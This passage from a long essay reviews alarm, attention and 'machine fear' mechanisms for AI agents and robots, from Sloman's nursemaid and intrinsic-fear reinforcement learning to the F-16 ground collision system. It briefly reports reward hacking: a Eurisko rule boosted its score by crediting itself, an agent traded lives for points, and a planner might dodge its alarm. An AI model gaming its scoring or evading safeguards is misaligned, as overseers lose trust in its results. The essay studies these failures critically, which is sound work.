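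The alarm also gets an immediate boost if a plan fails or an assumption behind a goal turns out to be false. Norman and Long tested the mechanism on a simulated agent that runs a warehouse. In their example, a customer arrives early at time 20. The boost pushes the alarm for the customer's order over the threshold, and the agent starts work on the order. Because the agent is busy, its threshold rises. The alarm for restocking peaks at about time 35, but the agent doesn't consider restocking until time 50, well after it has served the customer.

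This behaviour is sensible for a warehouse. But the peak is supposed to mark the last safe moment to start, so an agent that ignored the alarm for another 15 units of time would have missed any goal with a firm deadline. Norman and Long accept that an agent may ignore a goal at full intensity if the threshold is high enough. They also admit that the agent can underestimate how long a job will take, and the alarm then peaks too late.

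Beaudoin had already proposed that the filter's threshold should depend on how busy the agent is. Norman's thesis adds an account of how this would work, relating the load on the agent's reasoning to how much time the agent has committed to action and how important the goals behind that action are. The threshold is meant to prevent what Norman calls cognitive overload, where an agent has so many goals to keep track of that it can no longer reach any useful decision. But it protects people only if the goals that concern them trigger alarms strong enough to exceed it.

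### Competition instead of a filter

In *On Attention Mechanisms for AGI Architectures*, Helgason, Nivel and Thórisson (2012), a group at Reykjavik University, argue against using filters at all. They say a filter discards information too early, before it is clear how much processing capacity the system will have. Their design for artificial general intelligence (systems that can learn new tasks in complex environments) instead gives every piece of information a priority and processes the highest priorities first for as long as capacity lasts.

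Suppose the system can examine five items per second and three arrive, with priorities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. A filter with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would discard two while most of the capacity sat idle, whereas competition would let the system examine all three. If ten items arrive, the weakest five go unexamined either way. Competition therefore has less advantage over a threshold that falls when the system is idle, as Norman's does, than over a fixed one.

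Two processes raise the priority of information at the same time. The first favors information that bears on the system's current goals and predictions. If the goal is to get an object to a particular place, everything about that object gains priority. The second favors information unlike anything the system has encountered before, whether or not it has any known relevance. Helgason and colleagues consider both necessary, because a system guided only by its goals would miss unexpected threats, and one guided only by novelty would struggle with any task that takes several steps. They say the system has to learn the right balance from experience, since it depends on the circumstances.

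The design treats information about the system's internal activity the same way as information from its sensors. A robot could therefore have the goal of keeping its planner responsive, and signs that the planner had stalled would gain priority just as a child's movement would. Helgason and colleagues wanted this mainly so that a system could manage its growth and reorganisation. It could also help with safety, because some dangers, such as a failing sensor, begin inside the machine.

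Some features that suit a self-directed learner are less suitable for a safety mechanism. The novelty process gives less priority to things the system has encountered many times, so the system would depend on the goal-driven process to notice a familiar danger. Learning the balance between the two processes from experience is also risky when a single mistake can kill someone. Helgason and colleagues criticise NARS, another architecture, because its developers must set the priorities of its original goals, which limits its autonomy. For safety, this may be an advantage, since a robot whose developers had fixed the priority of a child in its path couldn't learn to lower it.

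Two years later, Helgason, Thórisson and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Towards a General Attention Mechanism for Embedded Intelligent Systems* that a full implementation of the design "remains to be realized", though earlier systems had used the principles behind it. They also concluded that adding such a mechanism to an existing system would be very difficult, because attention affects how every part of the architecture works. This would make a guarantee harder to support, because a mechanism spread throughout the system has no small part to check, whereas an engineer can check a backup controller separately from the AI it overrides.

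### Missed alarms, dithering and goals that keep returning

A high threshold blocks real threats. The nursemaid's threshold rises when it is dealing with something urgent and important, but dangers in the nursery tend to occur together, since overcrowding leads to injuries, and deaths lead to illness. So the nursemaid would be least sensitive to new alarms when they were most likely to be real.

Beaudoin and Sloman partly solve this by letting very intense signals interrupt planning without any assessment. For example, a signal that a baby is at the very edge of a ditch may get through at once. In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* (2001), Sloman turns this into a separate alarm system that receives information from all parts of the machine and can redirect all of them. It reacts to simple patterns, which makes it fast but, in his word, "stupid". The filter would then block fewer warnings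 of real danger, but there would be more false alarms.

A low threshold has the opposite problem. Suppose two babies each need 6 seconds of help within the next 10. If the nursemaid finishes with one before turning to the other, it saves one baby. If new signals make it switch between them every second, it finishes at 11 and 12 seconds and saves neither.

*Improved animal like maintenance of homeostatic goals via flexible latching* describes a simple way to limit this kind of dithering. The agent normally sticks with its current goal, but re-evaluates its priorities if it detects a potentially relevant interruption. The interrupt triggers the re-evaluation without determining its outcome. This is safer than always acting on the latest alarm, provided the re-evaluation is quick enough.

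Even a well-chosen threshold doesn't stop a rejected goal from coming back. The filter relies on a quick estimate of insistence, and the slow assessment that rejects a goal happens afterwards. Unless the rejection lowers the goal's insistence, the goal can get through again a moment later. If each rejection takes 2 seconds and the goal returns 3 seconds after that, the system spends 40% of its time rejecting the same goal.

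Sloman's group called this state perturbance, a partial loss of control over attention. Sloman gives grief, infatuation and humiliation as human examples. A person may decide that it's useless to think about an embarrassing mistake and still find the thought returning. In Beaudoin and Sloman's account, the state counts as perturbance even when the thoughts don't interrupt, as long as they tend to. A demanding task may raise the threshold enough to keep them out for a while, which fits the common experience of worries returning when work stops.

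Designers can reduce the problem by having the system remember its decisions. The nursemaid keeps a record of the signals it has dealt with, since several nannies may report the same baby. Norman and Long lower an alarm once the agent has acted on it, then let it rise again so that the agent checks on the goal later. But a rejected alarm may be correct the next time. A baby resting safely near a ditch could start to crawl towards it, and a system that had learned to disregard signals about that baby would react too slowly. Norman and Long's boost for new dangers is meant to deal with such changes, but it works only if the agent detects them.

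### Is emotion a by-product or a component?

Perturbance looks like emotion, but it can arise in a machine without anyone building emotion into it. This is why the robot nursemaid became part of a dispute about whether intelligent machines need emotions.

One side holds that emotions serve a function. The psychologists Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird argued in 1987 that a mind made of many modules needs a way to coordinate them when a plan suddenly goes much better or worse than expected. In their theory, a simple signal then locks the whole system into one of about five modes, such as anxiety or anger, and each mode favours certain goals and actions. They thought such moments recur often enough for mammals to have evolved a special system for dealing with them. According to Sloman, the neurologist Antonio Damasio pointed out that patients with some kinds of frontal lobe damage lose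 both certain emotions and the ability to manage their lives, and he concluded that intelligence requires emotion.

Sloman replied that this conclusion does not follow, because the damage may have disabled an attention-control mechanism that both abilities depend on. He compared it to a computer that runs many programs at once and sometimes "thrashes", meaning that it spends more time switching between programs than running them. Damage that limited the computer to one program at a time would end the thrashing and also remove the benefits of running several, but this would not show that a computer needs thrashing to work well. Adding memory and processing power reduces thrashing and makes the computer more useful. Sloman thought that people could likewise often improve their lives by learning to avoid certain emotions.

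Beaudoin and Sloman also objected to Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory that emotion makes switching between goals possible. People's plans succeed and fail all day, usually without any emotion, and people can calmly rethink even very important goals, so switching doesn't require emotion.

Sloman's reply to Damasio shows that the patients don't settle the question, but it doesn't show that emotions are useless. Testing that would require removing the emotion while leaving the control of attention intact, which brain damage can't be relied on to do. A simulation can get closer. In MINDER1, perturbance arose from the interaction of parts built to process goals and manage attention, as one would expect if it were a by-product. This result applies only to perturbance, so some other emotional state, deliberately built in, might still improve a machine's performance.

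The two sides also disagree less than they appear to, because "emotion" covers several things. Sloman distinguishes primary emotions, such as being startled; secondary emotions, such as apprehension about a risky plan; and tertiary emotions, his later name for perturbances. He agrees that fast alarm systems are useful, that many human emotions seem to involve them, and that some emotions, such as aggression in defence of a nest, have important biological functions. His claim that emotions are side effects is most convincing for tertiary emotions, where attention is partly out of control.

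An engineer needs to know which parts a machine must have to respond to danger. Sloman criticised programs that store a number under a name such as "fear" and link it to a few rules, because the label can make a simple mechanism look like much more than it is.

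## Proposals to give machines a form of fear

If designers could list every danger a machine would face, they would not need to give it anything like fear. They could write a separate check and a separate response for each one. The case for machine fear rests on the dangers missing from the list. Norman, Ortony and Russell (2002), in *Affect and Machine Design*, call a specific solution to a known problem a strong method, and they agree that it is the best choice when engineers understand the situation and can predict the surroundings. Elsewhere, they argue, a machine also needs weak methods, which are less efficient and may fail but apply to many kinds of problem. They count affect as a weak method. By affect they mean the quick judgement that something is good or bad, safe or dangerous. (The first author is the psychologist Donald Norman, not Timothy Norman, who attached alarms to goals.)

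For example, a delivery robot's wheels might slip slightly while its camera drops a few frames and its planner runs slower than usual. None of these readings is alarming alone, and probably no engineer wrote a rule for the combination. A general alarm that added up the departures from normal could still slow the robot down.

A machine in an unpredictable place still needs some response to trouble that its designers did not foresee, even if Sloman is right that Damasio's patients with brain damage prove nothing about emotion.

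### A fast level that interrupts slower ones

Norman and colleagues divide processing into three levels. The lowest, Reaction, consists of fast detectors with fixed responses. Robots already have some, such as contact sensors and the cliff detectors that keep them from falling down stairs. When this level detects danger, it interrupts the levels above and starts an immediate response. It can't identify the cause of the problem, so the interrupt also triggers a search for it at the higher levels.

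The middle level, Routine, handles skilled behaviour and compares events with expectations. If a program reached a checkpoint much later or earlier than usual, the mismatch would raise an alarm. Reflection, at the top, monitors the system's own operations. It receives no data directly from the sensors and controls behaviour only by encouraging or inhibiting the level below.

Their main example is a set of computer disks that keeps all its data if one disk fails. Technicians sent to replace the failed disk occasionally pull out a working one by mistake, and the data are lost. In their design, the Reaction level detects the first failure. The Routine level then retrieves past cases in which repairs made things worse, and this raises what they call the system's anxiety. In response, the system saves its work more often, perhaps to another site, and postpones critical jobs.

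This reduces the damage when the technician pulls out the wrong disk, but doesn't make that mistake less likely. A failure at a random moment destroys an average of 12 hours of work if the system saves once a day, and half an hour if it saves every hour.

A robot could use the same kind of response around people. After a near miss, it might drive at 1 metre per second instead of 2 for ten minutes. Halving its speed would cut its braking distance to a quarter, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. The robot could then stop in a shorter distance for the next child, even if its noticing process were no better at detecting her.

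Norman and colleagues call their ideas incomplete and the implications for design "quite speculative". They expect affect to make machines more reliable, and their examples are mostly about protecting the machine and its work. They say the Reaction level is necessary for safety, but they do not estimate how many injuries to people it would prevent.

Some features copied from animals could also make a robot less safe. In Norman and colleagues' model, the higher levels can inhibit the Reaction level, and its responses can habituate. Inhibition could let a robot's route planner silence an alarm about a child, a danger Hyvärinen warns about. Norman and colleagues also describe how negative affect narrows attention, in extreme cases to the "tunnel vision" of stress. A robot that concentrated on the first child to run out might miss a second child behind her. Designers could leave these features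 out, although a Reaction level that never habituated would keep producing the same false alarms.

### Emotions that a machine cannot rewrite

The AI researcher Mark Waser applied a similar idea to machines that choose their own goals. *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* (Waser, 2010) proposes a hierarchy with a fixed, abstract goal at the top that is supposed to be best for everyone, including the machines. At the bottom are reflex-like "sensations, emotions, and attentional effects", which bias the machine towards reasonably correct behaviour. Waser intends these biases to work even when the machine is uncertain, immature, malfunctioning or sabotaged.

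The lower layer is useful because getting from an abstract goal to a particular action takes many steps. If a plan needs ten steps of reasoning and each is right 99% of the time, about one plan in ten contains a mistake. A reflex against driving into people does not depend on those steps. But it may depend on the same camera as the planner, in which case a saboteur who taped over the lens would both disable the reflex and mislead the planner.

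In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser (2014) argues that a machine needs emotions that it can't modify and that can overrule its reasoning. He says that people are good at justifying what benefits them, and that guilt and shame restrain them partly because nobody can edit these feelings at will. Waser believes that consequences ultimately matter in ethics, but since nobody can predict them reliably, he thinks that decisions must often follow firm rules instead.

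His evidence about machines comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko wrote its own rules of thumb and scored them by how useful they were. One rule reached nearly the highest possible score without discovering anything, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko produced a valuable conjecture. The rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, so they could have tampered with any safeguard in the same way. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code out of their reach.

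Eurisko is good evidence that a safeguard should be outside the control of the process it restrains, but not that the safeguard has to be an emotion. A braking rule that the process can't change would meet the same need. Even so, a planner that can't edit the alarm might learn to point the camera at places that rarely set off the alarm.

It is also unclear how far Waser's machine would protect people. He wants to score an action by its effect on other individuals' goals, such as survival and self-improvement, without distinguishing between humans and machines. If one person and two such machines were in danger, the scores could favour saving the machines. Waser criticises the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for holding that human needs should always come first, arguing that putting humanity first at everyone else's expense would be selfish and would increase the danger to humanity in the long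 run. He may be right ethically, but a guarantee of human safety has to treat harm to people as a separate category, and his scoring doesn't. The 2014 paper reports no test, so the machine's behaviour is also unknown.

### Learning what to fear

Detectors with fixed responses can't cover every danger, and someone has to decide what triggers the emotions Waser proposes. A machine could instead learn what to fear. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to do this in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions to take.

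They worked with the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes a given action now. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, training moves the estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the highest estimate for any action in the next state.

Deep Q-networks (DQNs) can lose the ability to avoid rare disasters. Once an agent learns to stay away from a cliff edge, it stops falling, so its recent experience contains no falls. As the network trains on that experience, it gradually loses what it learned about the edge, and the agent falls again. A large penalty for falling doesn't solve this because the penalty disappears from recent experience along with the falls. Lipton and colleagues compare the result to a self-driving car that must hit a few pedestrians from time to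 time to keep learning to avoid them.

Their solution adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates the chance that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the program stores the states within that radius as examples of danger and the earlier states as examples of safety. Catastrophes are rare enough for it to keep every danger example permanently. The fear model's output then reduces the DQN's learning target:

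y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action a′ in that state. F(s′) is the fear model's output, between 0 and 1, and λ is the fear factor, which sets how much reward a given amount of fear cancels.

Lipton and colleagues first tested the method on a simple game called *Adventure Seeker*. The player stands on a hill, at a position between 0 and 1, and moves up or down by 0.01 at a time, with some random noise. Each step earns a reward equal to the position, so higher positions earn more, but a player who goes past the top falls off. An ordinary DQN learned to avoid falling, but with further training it began always moving towards the edge. Agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. The fear factor was 40, so even a fear score of 0.05 brought a penalty of 2 points, equal to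 the reward for two steps at the very top.

In the second game, balancing a pole on a moving cart, some early runs with a short fear radius failed repeatedly because the fear model reacted only in the last five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to recover. Lipton and colleagues set the radius to 20 moves. Similarly, a delivery robot that travels at 2 metres per second and slows by 2 metres per second every second needs one second to stop. If it makes ten decisions a second, a five-step radius gives it only half a second of warning, while a 20-step radius gives it two seconds.

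They also tried three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, the fearful agent scored higher and died less often than the ordinary DQN. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, while the fearful agent learned to cross. In *Seaquest*, the fearful agent scored higher but died about as often as the ordinary one.

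Lipton and colleagues suggest that the *Seaquest* agent may have found a way of playing that gave up lives to gain points. A penalty allows this because enough points can outweigh it. With the fear factor of 0.5 used in these games, four steps with a fear score of 0.5 each would subtract one point in total. If those steps gained two points and had no other drawback, the agent would do better by taking them. A higher fear factor would increase the penalty, but it could also make the agent avoid useful actions.

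### What the proofs cover

Lipton and colleagues prove that a fear penalty need not reduce reward by much. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best possible policy (a rule for choosing actions) enters dangerous states with probability at most ε. Then the best policy under the fear penalty earns, on average, at most λε less, where λ is the fear factor. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04.

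Their assumptions also imply that the best policy under the penalty can't enter dangerous states more often than the best policy without it. If it did, it would incur more penalties without earning more reward, so it would not be the best policy under the penalty.

This resembles a safety guarantee, but it requires a fear model that makes no mistakes and training that finds the best policy. It also helps only if someone already knows that the best original policy is safe enough. A second theorem allows for mistakes in the fear model and shows that the loss they cause shrinks as the model gets more examples. That loss is also measured in reward, so the theorem doesn't put a limit on the number of catastrophes.

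The second theorem also needs an extra term if the agent's behaviour changes during training, because the fear model learns from states that the old policy visited and the new policy may visit others. This is a particular problem because the agent searches for high reward and low fear, so if the fear model wrongly gives a dangerous shortcut a score of zero, the agent has an incentive to take it.

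The danger examples come from catastrophes that have already happened. An agent can lose lives in *Seaquest* without harming anyone, but developers can't let a delivery robot hit children to teach it to avoid them. They could use simulated collisions or recordings of past accidents instead. The fear model's accuracy would then depend on how closely those examples match real streets.

### A penalty in training and an interrupt at run time

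Subtracting fear from a learning target changes the estimates that the DQN learns, whereas an interrupt suspends what a robot is doing. The trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate, with no separate alarm to interrupt it. A robot trained this way might avoid streets near schools. If a child ran out anyway, it would brake only if training had given braking the highest estimate in that situation.

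An interrupt would act while the robot was moving, so it could work even if the main policy were badly wrong, as long as the noticing process detected the child in time. The penalty can keep the robot out of places where an interrupt would come too late, so a designer might well want both.

One way to combine them is to use the trained fear model as the noticing process, but its score is not a reliable probability. Lipton and colleagues train the model on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, while dangerous states are much rarer in ordinary use. If one state in 1,000 is dangerous, a score of 0.5 from a model that had learned its training examples perfectly would correspond to a true probability of about 0.001, and a score of 0.9 to about 0.009.

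The correction makes a large difference to the delivery robot, which should stop when the probability of a child in its path exceeds 0.001. That probability corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.5, so the threshold for the uncorrected score should be 0.5. If the designer set it at 0.001 instead, the robot would stop whenever the probability of a child exceeded about one in a million, and it might hardly move.

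### Fear in driving and medicine

*Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies learned fear to simulated driving. The researchers modelled the function of the amygdala, a part of the brain that helps produce defensive responses to threats, and used the model to help an agent learn defensive driving. Like intrinsic fear, this form of fear works by shaping what the agent learns.

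They report that the agent committed fewer safety violations, outperformed the other learning agents they tested, and performed comparably to 30 certified human drivers in a range of dangerous situations. NTU (2024), the Singapore university where He worked, adds that the agent had fewer collisions and traffic violations than other driving programs in ambiguous situations, and that it was better than the human drivers at avoiding a collision when another vehicle suddenly cut into its lane. Overall performance could still be comparable if the human drivers did as well or better in other situations.

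These results are encouraging for the method, but a comparison with 30 people can't establish that a car is safe enough for public roads. If 30 drivers each faced a situation once and the true crash rate was nearly 10%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of them crashed. The rate of serious accidents on real roads is far lower than 10%, so an agent could match all 30 drivers and still be much more dangerous than an average driver.

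There is less evidence for giving medical AI a form of fear. *Embedding Fear in Medical AI* (2025), a proposal from Comenius University in Bratislava, describes a module that would run constantly alongside a medical AI system. It would estimate the risk of serious harm and the uncertainty of that estimate, and refer worrying cases to a doctor. Training would also penalise harmful choices, so the design includes both a penalty and an interrupt.

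In the proposal's main example, an AI system is considering whether to recommend surgery on a bulging blood vessel in the brain. It estimates a 7% risk of catastrophic bleeding, which is above the permitted level, and the patient's unusual anatomy makes the estimate uncertain. The module therefore holds back the recommendation and alerts the surgeon, who makes the final decision. The proposal does not give the module a veto, because many necessary treatments are dangerous.

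The proposal calls the method "purely theoretical at this stage" and acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that a medical AI with such a module would outperform one without it. Its formula also shows why testing matters. The module calculates

U = w₁R − w₂B − w₃UQ,

where R is the risk, B the expected benefit, UQ the uncertainty and the w's are weights, and it refers the case to a doctor when U falls below a threshold. But in this formula a higher risk raises U, which makes a referral less likely.

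If every weight is 1, the benefit is 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.2 and the threshold is −0.5, then a risk of 7% gives a U of −0.63, which is below the threshold, so the module calls the doctor. A risk of 70% raises U to 0, and the module does not call. In a working system, this mistake would prevent the call in the most dangerous cases. Swapping the signs of risk and benefit would correct it.

Even with the right formula, the threshold would be hard to choose. *Embedding Fear in Medical AI* warns that an overcautious system might wait for a doctor's approval while a patient needed immediate treatment. It suggests setting a higher threshold for emergencies and letting the machine continue with low-risk care while it waits. But mistakes can do the most harm in emergencies, so a higher threshold would have to save enough time to justify the additional mistakes it would let through.

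An attacker who altered a patient's readings could also make the module halt treatment repeatedly or miss a real danger. The proposal recommends checking important readings through several independent channels. This would help against an attacker who controlled one sensor, but not against one with access to the hospital's whole record system.

The module feels nothing and consists of risk estimates, penalties and thresholds, so "fear" may simply be a new name for familiar methods. According to the proposal, fear offers more than simple risk assessment, but the module adds no entirely new mechanism to reinforcement learning and mainly changes the emphasis. One claimed practical advantage is that engineers can inspect and adjust an explicit module, whereas a system that learns from doctors' past decisions may pick up their caution without anyone knowing how much.

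### Whose harm sets off the alarm

A machine that faithfully copied animal fear would protect itself, which some engineers want. In *A Neuro-Inspired Control Architecture to Enhance Robot Self-Preservation and Adaptation*, Usai modelled the amygdala as a reinforcement learning agent and linked it to a controller that plans the robot's movements, to help the robot preserve itself among obstacles of varying risk. According to Usai, the system adapted better than standard controllers. An owner has good reason to want a robot that preserves itself, but self-preservation would not necessarily protect a child who is too light to damage the robot.

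Defenders of machine fear can reply that it need not serve the same purpose as animal fear. The catastrophe in Lipton and colleagues' formula doesn't have to happen to the machine. In their Atari games it was the player's death, but a developer could label injuries to pedestrians as catastrophes, and the mathematics would be the same.

This answers the objection in principle, but it depends entirely on the labels. A robot can easily record damage to its own wheels, but it has no sensor for a child's broken wrist, so someone else has to report the injury. Minor injuries and frightening near misses may never be reported.

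In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard proposes giving machines positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when people are unhappy. He argues that fixed laws couldn't control highly intelligent machines, just as a fixed set of rules couldn't describe all their behaviour. However, happiness is an imperfect guide to safety, because a passenger may enjoy a fast ride that puts cyclists in danger.

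In 2016, Christian Balkenius, Lola Cañamero and colleagues outlined robots whose moral behaviour would develop from their own bodily values and experience, and which could learn moral emotions by observing others. Signs of harm to another creature could trigger a response in such a robot without any reasoning about moral principles. For instance, a cry of pain might make the robot stop pushing a door against someone's hand.

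This would give the robot an interrupt that serves other people. It would work best when harm builds gradually, since a quick response to the first cry could prevent a worse injury. It would be much less useful in a collision, where the cry comes after the impact. A child who hasn't seen the robot shows no fear beforehand, and an unconscious person shows no distress at all. To protect them, the robot would have to predict the harm, which brings back the problem of finding enough good examples.

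People inside a vehicle can sometimes give earlier warning. HealthDay's *Passengers Brain Signals May Help Self Driving Cars Make Safer Choices* describes a system that combines measurements of passengers' brain activity with a car's driving software. When the signals indicate that passengers are experiencing more risk or stress, the car drives more cautiously. The fear is the passenger's, and the car responds to it at run time. But a sleeping passenger would give no warning, and a nervous one might cause many false alarms. The system also cannot detect fear in pedestrians outside the car.

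### When fear spreads too far

People with phobias avoid things that pose little danger, and a machine with learned fear could do the same. Lipton and colleagues' method labels every state shortly before a catastrophe as dangerous, including those that had nothing to do with its cause. If a robot skids on ice while passing a red postbox, several of the states labelled dangerous will include the postbox. Normally, many safe trips past other postboxes would show that the ice caused the skid.

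Avoidance can prevent this correction. If the fear penalty makes the robot take routes without postboxes, the robot collects few safe examples with postboxes in them. The original danger examples stay in storage forever, which protects the robot from forgetting real dangers but also preserves its mistakes.

An unnecessary detour does little harm, but excessive fear can make a machine dangerous. A car that brakes hard for every shadow may cause a rear-end collision. A robot that swerves away from postboxes may enter the path of a cyclist. The robot's owner may also turn the fear factor down, which would weaken its response to children as well as to postboxes.

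Hu, Mo and colleagues combine fear with curiosity in *"Feariosity"-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation*, on the grounds that animals balance the two when they explore. Curiosity could bring an agent back to places it had wrongly learned to avoid. But the agent can't tell from its own avoidance whether a fear is mistaken, so some of the places it returns to will be dangerous. Such experiments are much safer in simulation than on a street. Developers could also have people review the danger examples and remove irrelevant ones, although a reviewer might remove a relevant one by mistake.

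### The affect dilemma

The designs discussed so far treat fear as a mechanism. A machine that really felt fear could suffer, which would raise a further problem. In 2012, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz described an "affect dilemma" for artificial agents, arguing that there are moral reasons both for and against giving them affect.

A machine that handles people without anything like affect may hurt them. It might keep lifting a frightened patient because it had no rule to stop when she was distressed. If affect helps machines respond better to unforeseen trouble, as Norman and colleagues expect, leaving it out could lead to deaths.

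Hyvärinen considers it essential to fear and pain that people can't switch them off, but that is also what makes them so unpleasant. Waser wants machines to have emotions that they can't switch off either. If such a machine were conscious, it might suffer from alarms it couldn't stop. If it only appeared to feel fear, people might still become attached to it, and someone might risk injury to rescue it.

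Engineers can try to avoid the dilemma by building the function of fear without the feeling. A threshold on a distance sensor can stop a robot, and hardly anyone thinks the sensor suffers. This is a good reason to use the simplest mechanism that works. The approach is less reassuring for a machine whose alarms could take over everything it was doing, change how it reasoned and stay beyond its control, because nobody knows whether a machine could have such alarms without feeling anything.

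## Automatic ground collision avoidance in aircraft

Since 2014, some F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a computer system that can take control from the pilot. It compares the aircraft's predicted flight path with a map and pulls the aircraft up when a crash is imminent. The system does this without anything like fear. It is meant to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

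The Air Force tried warnings first. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain that a warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react and pull up. Such early warnings often went off when nothing was wrong, so pilots learned to ignore them. Pilots also missed real warnings because they were overloaded, absorbed in another task, disoriented or unconscious. Extra training didn't help, and experience made no difference to the crash rate. An automatic system doesn't have to allow for a person's reaction time, so it can wait to act until the pilot could no longer avoid the crash.

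### How the system takes control

In each software cycle, Auto GCAS calculates where the aircraft would go if a recovery began immediately. The system always recovers the aircraft by rolling until the wings are level, then pulling up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.

The software then finds the aircraft's position on a digital map of ground elevation and scans the terrain ahead. The scanned area is usually a fan, which leans into any turn. In a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could pull out in any direction. The software divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each to build a side-on profile of the ground. If the predicted recovery path touches this profile, the software starts the recovery. A pilot can therefore dive steeply without setting off the system, as long as a pull-up would still clear the ground.

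The last safe moment to start a recovery depends heavily on what the aircraft is doing. Suppose it is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, and pulls up at 5 g. About 1 g offsets gravity, which leaves 4 g, or 39 metres per second squared, to bend the flight path. At constant speed the aircraft follows a circle with a radius of 250²/39, or about 1,600 metres, and loses 1,600 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 214 metres, before it is level. If it is upside down and needs two seconds to roll upright first, it loses another 250 metres. A warning for a pilot who took three seconds to react would have to come 375 metres higher, and every safe dive that passed through those 375 metres would set it off.

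During the recovery, the software commands the roll and the pull-up and can cancel the pilot's inputs, then quickly returns control to the pilot. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who passed out under high g-forces and survived because the system flew the recovery. According to Defence Blog, pilots can override the system, which is useful if it is wrong but also lets a disoriented pilot cancel a correct recovery.

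The part of the system that moves the controls runs on duplicated hardware and must meet the certification standards for flight-critical equipment. Other parts may run on ordinary electronics with no duplicate. Separate software monitors the health of these parts and determines whether an automatic recovery would be safe.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order of precedence. The system must not cause an accident ("do no harm"), must not prevent the pilot from carrying out the mission ("do not interfere"), and must prevent collisions with the ground. If an attempt to prevent a collision might violate either of the first two, the system becomes inactive.

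Although the system is meant to prevent collisions, it switches itself off if it can't verify the aircraft's orientation, according to FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to open-source versions of the technology. If the sensors showed level flight while the aircraft was upside down, a pull-up would drive it into the ground.

Bloomfield and Rushby count the Boeing 737's MCAS software among the most egregious recent system failures. After faulty readings from a single sensor, MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down against the pilots' efforts, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

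An automatic system can easily do more harm than good when the accident it prevents is rare. Suppose that without the system, pilots would fly into the ground once every 100,000 flight hours. A system that prevented all of these crashes but caused one every 50,000 hours would double the number of crashes.

The second requirement matters because pilots can switch the system off. If one version would prevent 98% of crashes but annoys pilots so much that they switch it off half the time, it prevents about 49%. A more cautious version that pilots always leave on is much safer, even if it prevents only 90%. Engineers can also improve both figures at once. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that test crews flew more than 2,000 automatic recoveries during a 2010 project, and that engineers have since adjusted the path predictions and altitude buffers to protect more of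 the flight envelope with fewer nuisance activations.

The ranking can't be absolute, though. Any system that can move the controls has some chance of causing an accident, so engineers who took "do no harm" literally would never switch it on. They have to decide how small a risk is acceptable, which requires weighing probabilities and consequences, as in the threshold rule.

The order also suits cases where the same person is disrupted by false alarms and protected by true ones. A delivery robot's needless stops inconvenience its owner, but its failure to stop can injure a child. Ranking "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" there would put the owner's convenience ahead of the child's safety.

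### Counting the saves

The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, by the latest count from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the company's chief executive in Israel gave this count when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists these as 12 separate saves, so one of the aircraft presumably had two people on board.

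Some other fighters also have a version of the system. In April 2022, The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* put the total saved at 12 F-16s and three F-22s. But Lockheed Martin accepted only one of the F-22 saves, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In that June 2020 case, a disoriented pilot had rolled past vertical and was descending at about 600 miles per hour when the software took over. In one of the disputed cases, from 2016, the system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. The Air Force Safety Center counted this as a save because he had been disoriented and, without the alert, would probably have flown below the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water.

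Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, so some disagreement is inevitable. The count also leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. If these make up 75% of all F-16 deaths, it could prevent about 74% of the total. This is an estimate by one of the system's developers and isn't based on the number of saves.

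The FAA VAIL Project claims that F-16s had no such crashes in the roughly eight years after the system was introduced. That would be stronger evidence than a list of successes, but only for aircraft with the system, which about a third of the Air Force's F-16s lacked in 2022. The claim may also predate a crash in South Korea in May 2023.

### When the protection fails

In the South Korean case, an F-16 took off into thick cloud and had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds later. Within about 30 seconds it had lost its navigation system, its main horizon display and Auto GCAS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024). The pilot became disoriented and ejected at 710 feet. Auto GCAS is supposed to save pilots who become disoriented in cloud, but its noticing process depended on the same electrical supply as the pilot's instruments, so the failure that disoriented him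 also disabled the system.

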